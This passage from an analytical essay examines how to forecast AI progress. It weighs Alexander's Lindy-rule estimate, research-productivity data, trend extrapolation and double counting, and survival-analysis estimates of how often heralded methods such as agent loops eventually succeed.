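One objection to the Lindy rule is that researchers may have found the easiest ideas first. Alexander answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He notes that the number of AI researchers has risen at an unprecedented pace, and that AI systems will soon add to this growth. He therefore expects the next paradigm to come even sooner than the rule predicts, and calls the rule a useful upper bound on the wait.

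In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat the rate of growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth that each researcher produces has fallen by a factor of 41.

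These figures fit the first half of Alexander's answer. More researchers and harder ideas have roughly offset each other in many fields, and progress has stayed fairly steady. Alexander had drawn this conclusion in 2018 on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort, because if growth kept pace with the number of researchers, the US economy would now be growing by about 50 percent a year.

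The evidence gives less support to the second half, that an unusually fast rise in the number of researchers will bring the next breakthrough forward. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so quickly because effort rose so quickly. If ideas become harder to find as people use them up, more researchers will use them up sooner. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that looked for this effect in machine learning. He compared the number of people publishing on computer vision with progress on 56 measures of performance. The number of researchers had grown about tenfold, with no visible increase in the rate of progress. The results for language processing were similar. His data stop before ChatGPT, so we can't use them to judge whether the far larger investment since then has had the same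 effect.

Extra researchers may also crowd into the same subjects. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers and found that attention had narrowed sharply since 2017. More than half of the researchers who changed subfields moved into AI. Lu and colleagues also tracked new nouns in paper summaries as a rough measure of new ideas. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new nouns, then a steeper decline than the one before. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough uses up more of the variety that the next one would have come from.

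That would count against the expectation that breakthroughs will speed up, but nouns are a poor proxy for methods, because a fashion for naming models could produce hundreds of them while a successful new method needs only one. Lu and colleagues also have only three cycles to compare, and they acknowledge that the latest is too recent for a firm conclusion. Their finding on concentration is more solid, and it shows that ten times as many researchers need not make ten times as many different attempts.

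Economists also disagree about what Bloom and colleagues' figures mean. An OECD discussion of crop yields points out that constant research effort produced constant absolute gains, which only look like a decline when expressed as percentages. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of a cook who invents one recipe a year. The collection grows by 10 percent when it contains ten recipes and by 1 percent when it contains a hundred, though the cook is as inventive as ever. An addition rate depends on the number of new recipes. But Bloom and colleagues define ideas as percentage improvements, which suits AI methods better because a compute-equivalent gain is also a multiple of what came before.

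AI systems that do research could raise the rate of breakthroughs by adding far more researchers than universities ever could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conservatively estimates that a hundredfold increase in research effort over one year would be equivalent to speeding up research about 30 times. It also warns that extra thinking becomes less useful if laboratories and equipment don't keep up. In AI research, that equipment includes the computing power needed for experiments. The possibility of AI researchers is still a better reason to expect faster breakthroughs than the growth in human researchers, because it doesn't depend on the past pattern continuing.

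So Alexander may be right that the gaps between breakthroughs will shrink, but treating nine years as an upper bound is risky. Even under his own rule, nine years is the median, so there is a 50% chance that the wait will be longer.

### Trends that already include the failures

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate the measured trend rather than try to predict breakthroughs. Forgetting failures does little harm to such a forecast, because the trend already reflects the success rate of the period it covers, even if nobody knows what that rate was. METR's graph of time horizons, for example, records only what the models could do. If a laboratory spent half of 2024 on a method that didn't work, the next point on the graph is lower than it would have been if the method had succeeded.

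*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compared several measures of progress with the available computing power and number of researchers. The long "AI winters", when funding fell after earlier promises had failed, don't stand out as exceptions in its model, though one would expect them to. Most of the long-run data are counts of papers and patents, which measure activity better than ability, but they also include ratings for computer chess. Still, someone could have extrapolated those trends in 1975 without a list of the failed methods.

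The mistake to avoid with a trend is adding the expected breakthroughs on top. Suppose some measure of AI performance has been growing fourfold each year, with a factor of 2 coming from more computing power and a factor of 2 from new methods. Over three years, the trend predicts

4³ = 64 times

the present level. Of that, 2³ = 8 comes from computing power and another 8 from new methods. Now suppose a forecaster expects a breakthrough worth a factor of 10 during those three years and multiplies again, to get 640. The past trend already contained breakthroughs, so this forecast counts new methods twice. If the forecaster thinks new methods will be worth a factor of 10 in total, instead of the usual 8, the right answer is 8 × 10 = 80.

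A breakthrough should raise the forecast only to the extent that it is larger than the breakthroughs that produced the trend, or comes sooner than their pace would suggest. This could happen if AI systems took over much of the research, or if the number of methods that laboratories can afford to try changed suddenly.

Forecasters can avoid double counting by building the forecast from its parts, but the forecast then depends on the hit rate again, so forgetting failures can badly distort it. Suppose computing power grows by the same factor of eight, and four candidate methods would each triple performance if they worked. A forecaster with the correct hit rate of 25 percent expects one success and a 24-fold gain (8 × 3). A forecaster who forgets failures and uses a hit rate of 75 percent expects three successes and a 216-fold gain (8 × 3³). The true total could be lower than either, because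 published gains are often too large and overlap with each other, as the retests showed.

Extrapolation is also subject to survivorship bias, because people remember the trends that lasted. In an exchange at Astral Codex Ten, a defender of the method cites Moore's law, US economic growth and solar panels, which are all famous partly because they went on for so long. Alexander's examples of wrong predictions that a trend would level off have the same weakness. One is a forecast from early 2026 that METR's curve was about to flatten, which the next model's result soon contradicted. To find out how often trends continue, someone would have to choose a set of them in advance and include unremarkable ones.

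*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), which studied machine learning benchmarks, comes closer to this. It found that a model of steadily shrinking improvements could predict new records better than assuming there would be none. Sudden large improvements were fairly unlikely under that model, but it could not rule them out.

Trends sometimes break. Douglas and Verstyuk quote earlier research finding that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubled about every 18 months until 2010 and about every 6 months from then until 2022. Extrapolating the old trend from 2010 would have predicted eight doublings in 12 years, or a 256-fold increase. At the new pace there were 24 doublings, or about a 17-million-fold increase. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than 65,000, for reasons unrelated to forgotten failures.

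### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

Alexander thinks even a new paradigm wouldn't change the trend much. In his account, new paradigms let progress continue after an old method stops turning extra computing power into better results. While language models keep improving, labs have little reason to risk switching methods. If the models stop improving, he expects the labs to switch to another method within a few months and carry on from the same point at the same rate. A forecaster could then extend the present curve without knowing which method will be in use.

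Alexander's own example of the airspeed record shows how a series of technologies can sustain a trend and how that trend can end. Jet engines replaced propellers, and each new technology took over when the last one reached its limit. Then the record stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody built a successor. Alexander says there was too little demand for anything faster. AI companies have far more reason to pay for the next step, so the comparison doesn't suggest that AI is about to stall. But anyone who had extended the curve of earlier records would have expected another technology to arrive in time to continue it.

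However, it seems that a new method can change the slope of a trend as well as extend it. The switch to deep learning is on Alexander's list, and computing power for training began to grow three times as fast at about the same time. Computing power is an input, so this doesn't prove that performance also improved faster. But Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI patents, which had doubled about every ten years over the long run, have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years since 2012. METR's figures also suggest that progress has become faster since the arrival of reasoning models. The time horizon doubled about every four and a half months on average from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months.

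In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, some of Alexander's readers doubted that the laboratories are waiting for language models to fail before they look for an alternative, since companies are racing to build AGI and some already work on other approaches. One reader replied that Alexander was still right that nobody would put full effort into the search until language models failed. But if the laboratories have been trying seriously for years, their lack of success so far is a reason to expect the search to take longer than a few months.

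Readers also disagreed about whether current trends measure the right thing. One pointed out that being good at tasks is separate from being able to learn new ones. If continual learning is what AI still lacks, METR's curve could keep rising for years without any progress toward it. Another suspected that the companies could already build a model that keeps learning, but have little use for one while they release a new model every few months.

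Alexander's estimate of a few months depends on the hit rate, unlike his use of the Lindy rule. He assumes that the laboratories have a stock of proposals and that at least one will work. With four proposals, each with an independent 25 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 percent.

With the inflated hit rate of 75 percent, the chance that at least one of the four proposals succeeds is 99.6 percent. A forecaster who remembered only the successes would think a replacement was almost certain, even though the chance that all four would fail was nearly one in three. Proposals from the same few laboratories may also share weaknesses, which would make it more likely that they all fail. If Lu and colleagues are right that researchers increasingly work on the same things, the stock may contain fewer different ideas than its size suggests.

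## Methods that failed at first and worked later

At the end of 2023, it would have been fair to call agent loops a failure. Three years later, agents finish software jobs that would take a person days. Judging methods too early makes them seem to succeed less often than they do, which is the opposite of the error caused by forgetting failures. Medical statisticians have ways to handle patients whose outcome is not yet known, and these work fairly well for AI methods too.

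### Failed or unfinished

A trial of a cancer treatment usually ends while many patients are still well. Their cases are *censored*, which means researchers might know that a patient has gone four years without a relapse, but not whether one will come later. Cases of promising AI methods can be censored too, except that the event being waited for is a success. If a method that looked promising in 2023 has not succeeded by the end of 2026, we know only that it did not succeed in those three years.

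Suppose someone tracks ten methods that were expected to bring large gains. Three have succeeded, after one, two and three years. Of the other seven, two are 18 months old, two are 30 months old and three are at least four years old. Three out of ten is a success rate of 30 percent, but this counts even the 18-month-old methods as failures. Leaving out the four youngest of the seven gives three out of six, or 50 percent. That is too high, because it leaves out young methods only if they have not succeeded.

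The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each method for as long as anyone has followed it. If *n* methods are still waiting just before a success and *d* of them succeed, the share that goes on waiting is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion that has not succeeded after *t* years:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*/*n*)

| Years since heralded | Still waiting (*n*) | Succeed (*d*) | Share that goes on waiting | *S*(*t*) |
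|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 58% |

By this estimate, 42 percent of methods succeed within three years.

The calculation assumes that the censored methods have the same prospects as the others, which is doubtful in AI because researchers abandon methods that look hopeless, much as patients may leave a trial because they are getting worse. Treating an abandoned method as unfinished makes the hit rate look too high. A better language model can also help methods of every age at once, so a method heralded in 2025 may succeed after fewer years than one heralded in 2020.

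### Methods that never succeed

The Kaplan-Meier estimate doesn't reveal whether the remaining 58 percent are slow or hopeless. A cure model allows for both. In medicine it includes a group of cured patients who will never relapse, and the equivalent group here, rather confusingly, is the methods that will never work. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* gives the formula, which in this setting becomes

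*S*(*t*) = (1 − *π*) + *π* × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

where *π* is the share of methods that will eventually succeed and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of those that are still waiting after *t* years.

The invented data fit two very different accounts. In one, *π*, the share of methods that ever work, is 42 percent and all of those methods have already worked, so none of the remaining methods will succeed in the next three years. In the other, *π* is 100 percent and methods succeed at a steady rate, half of them within 3.8 years, so 42 percent of the remaining methods will succeed in the next three years.

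Only a longer record can separate the two. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, explain that a survival curve levelling off above zero gives the share of cured patients only if the study has lasted long enough. People who judge this by eye tend to stop too soon and overestimate that share. Yuen and Musta propose treating a study as long enough in practice when less than, for example, 1 percent of the eventual relapses are still to come.

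If half of the AI methods that eventually succeed do so within four years, and half of the remainder succeed in each four-year period after that, it takes about 27 years for 99 percent of them to succeed. Nobody has followed methods for improving large language models for nearly that long, so any estimate of how many will never work is mostly a guess.

### Four verdicts at two dates

The next table gives each of the four methods one point if it delivered what its promoters promised, half a point if its gain was real but smaller, and zero if it did little better than a simple alternative. The scores are rough judgements.

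| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loops | 0: lost track of jobs with more than a few steps | 1: finish long software jobs that a program can check |
| Prompt search | ½: useful gains on some tasks | ½: useful for tuning particular systems |
| Retrieval | ½: fewer false statements, but no cure | ½: no comparable test shows a cure |
| Long context | ½: read long documents, but missed scattered facts | ½: finds passages very well, but still needs outside memory |
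| Hit rate, full successes only | 0% | 25% |
| Hit rate with half points | 38% | 63% |

Reclassifying agent loops raises the hit rate by 25 points under either kind of scoring because there are only four methods. On the earlier invented list of 12 methods with three successes, one late success would raise the hit rate from 25 to 33 percent. The four methods were also chosen because they had disappointed people, so neither 25 nor 63 percent estimates the hit rate for heralded methods in general.

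The zero for agent loops in 2024 is a little too low. OpenAI's o1 came out that December, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put its time horizon at 39 minutes, at a 50 percent success rate. But that is well short of running projects without supervision, which is what people promoting agent loops in 2023 said they would do.

The full point for agent loops in 2026 is generous. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Newsroom America reports that developers have more trouble using reinforcement learning when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked, as when choosing a research direction. Giving agent loops half a point for this reason would make the hit rate 50 percent if half points count and zero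 if only full successes count.

### Whose success was it?

Much of the later success of agent loops came from better models. Kwa and colleagues ran most models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o in the same basic loop. They also read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, much as BabyAGI kept returning to its first task, and o1 did so in 2. They gave o1 a somewhat different loop because it had trouble acting as an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from the loop.

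Later models could complete much longer tasks in loops that were hardly more complicated. On the same set of tasks, METR measured a horizon about 90 times as long for Claude Opus 4.5, running in ReAct, as for GPT-4. A more elaborate scaffold didn't help Opus 4.5. When METR (2026) compared ReAct with Claude Code by repeatedly resampling the results, Claude Code came out ahead only 50.7 percent of the time. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. These commercial programs may be at a disadvantage in such tests because they are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

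A much larger experiment also found that the model mattered most. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two kinds of loop more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight areas of science. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation in success that the analysis could explain, and the choice of loop accounted for 1.5 percent.

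But these studies compare one loop with another, so they can't show how much a loop adds to a model that has none.

The choice of loop can also matter more than these results suggest. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by around 30 points. The effect doesn't always shrink as models improve, and among Anthropic's models it grew on the harder questions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved by at least one scaffold, so choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given a perfect score. But that would require knowing the results in advance, and some of the gain probably comes just from having several tries. The study concludes that the effects of models and scaffolds are "not cleanly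 separable".

If reinforcement learning is what made agent loops work, adding them to Alexander's list of breakthroughs would count one advance twice, because the same kind of training produced the reasoning models already on the list. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, with rewards for finishing the task, could explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. Adding agent loops would give four breakthroughs in the nine years from 2017 instead of three, and raise the chance of another within three years from 63 to 74 percent.

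Agent loops belong in the hit rate as a late success, whoever deserves the credit, because that rate measures whether promises came true. Reinforcement learning should appear once in the addition rate, which counts advances. A forecaster should be careful about treating late successes as independent, because one advance can improve several methods. Reinforcement learning helped agents write software, and it also trained Deep Research to search repeatedly, which made retrieval more useful.

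### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit grows with computing power may show only a modest gain in a small test, and might even make a small model worse.

To see how, suppose that a method's compute-equivalent gain is

(*C*/*C*₀)^0.3

where *C* is the computing power used for training and *C*₀ is the amount at which the method breaks even. With a tenth of *C*₀, the gain is 0.5, so the method appears to waste half the computing power. It doubles efficiency at 10 times *C*₀ and multiplies it by 8 at 1,000 times *C*₀. A researcher who could afford only the smallest experiment would sensibly give up.

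The transformer was easier to recognise because its advantage over the LSTM was already clear in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 computing budgets. Another method could have improved just as quickly from a lower starting point and gone unnoticed.

Lack of scale doesn't excuse every failed method, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined benefit of the newer transformer components they tested barely changed with scale, and neither did the advantage of one common optimiser over another. The gains from newer optimisers shrank as models grew. A developer who thinks a method needs scale should therefore test it at several sizes and show that the gain rises with size. This is weaker evidence than a large test, but much better than an untested claim.

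### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks achieved broad success more than fifty years after the first bold promises about them. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early network with one layer of adjustable connections. The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that such networks could not learn certain basic distinctions, and interest in neural networks fell.

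Backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers in the 1980s, and banks used these networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but most specialists in computer vision still preferred other methods. In 2012, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent in a contest to identify the contents of photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. It combined backpropagation and a type of network from the 1980s with some newer training techniques. Its training also used 1.2 million labelled photographs and two fast graphics chips, neither of which was available in the 1980s.

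A judge would have scored neural networks as a failure in 1970, a partial success in 2000 and a full success soon after 2012. Even a 40-year follow-up would have missed the full success. Rosenblatt's perceptron still hadn't done what the Navy expected, so the success belongs to the broad idea of neural networks.

Defending a disappointing method by citing neural networks, as people often do, is survivorship bias again, because people remember the ideas that later succeeded. Expert systems, which reason from rules that people write down, are just as old. Ríos-García and colleagues trace them to DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out the structure of molecules, and note that laboratories still use systems of this type. But expert systems never became the general route to AI that many people expected in the 1980s. To learn how often disappointing methods later succeed, someone would have to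 follow all the ideas that looked weak in 1970, including those now forgotten.

### Promises with a deadline

Fixing the deadline and the measure of success before the results are in makes it possible to prove a promise wrong, even if the method might still succeed later. If a method misses its deadline but works five years afterwards, a forecaster can add a late success to the record and leave the original miss in place. Someone planning for next year needs the share of methods that succeed on time, while someone deciding whether to abandon an idea needs the share that ever succeed.

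Because Yuen and Musta are estimating how many patients are cured for good, they assume that a study is too short unless there is strong evidence that it is long enough. The same assumption is sensible when deciding whether an AI method will never work. But when a method was promised by a certain date, waiting for such evidence would let its promoters extend their own deadline.

A good forecast specifies the version of the test as well as the date. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, then at 214 minutes after changing its set of tasks in January 2026. A promise of a three-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, would have failed on the old tasks and succeeded on the new ones. The same change lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. Preferably, the test should also be able to measure the promised result. In May 2026 METR warned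 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so at that point they could not have shown whether a promise of 40 hours had been met.

Most promoters of AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave no deadline, so the end-of-2024 deadline was chosen afterwards. Someone who chose the end of 2026 instead could count the same promise as kept. Aschenbrenner's hope of onboarding a model runs to the end of 2027, so there is still time to agree on a test for it.

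### Successes that nobody heralded

A list of publicised methods also misses advances that arrived without much publicity. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it on translation and on analysing English grammar. Early experiments that year used human feedback to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Both methods are on Alexander's list, but hardly anyone in 2017 promised that they would lead to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

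Less famous examples include better training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study's claim of a tenfold efficiency gain from a carefully filtered collection of web text, although most older collections were within a factor of three of each other. They also mention FlashAttention, which computes attention using less time and energy without reducing the number of calculations. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure these savings. Other changes get little publicity but matter a great deal to companies in the middle of expensive training runs, mainly because they make training less likely to break down.

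Successes that nobody heralded count toward the addition rate (successes per year) but not toward the hit rate for heralded methods. Multiplying the number of heralded methods per year by their hit rate therefore underestimates the addition rate unless every success was heralded. In the earlier invented example, three of 12 heralded methods succeeded over nine years. If two unheralded methods had also succeeded, the hit rate would still be 25 percent, but the addition rate would rise from 0.33 to 0.56 a year. A forecaster who watched only the publicised methods would miss two of the five successes, and might assume that research had made little progress in a year when it received little publicity.
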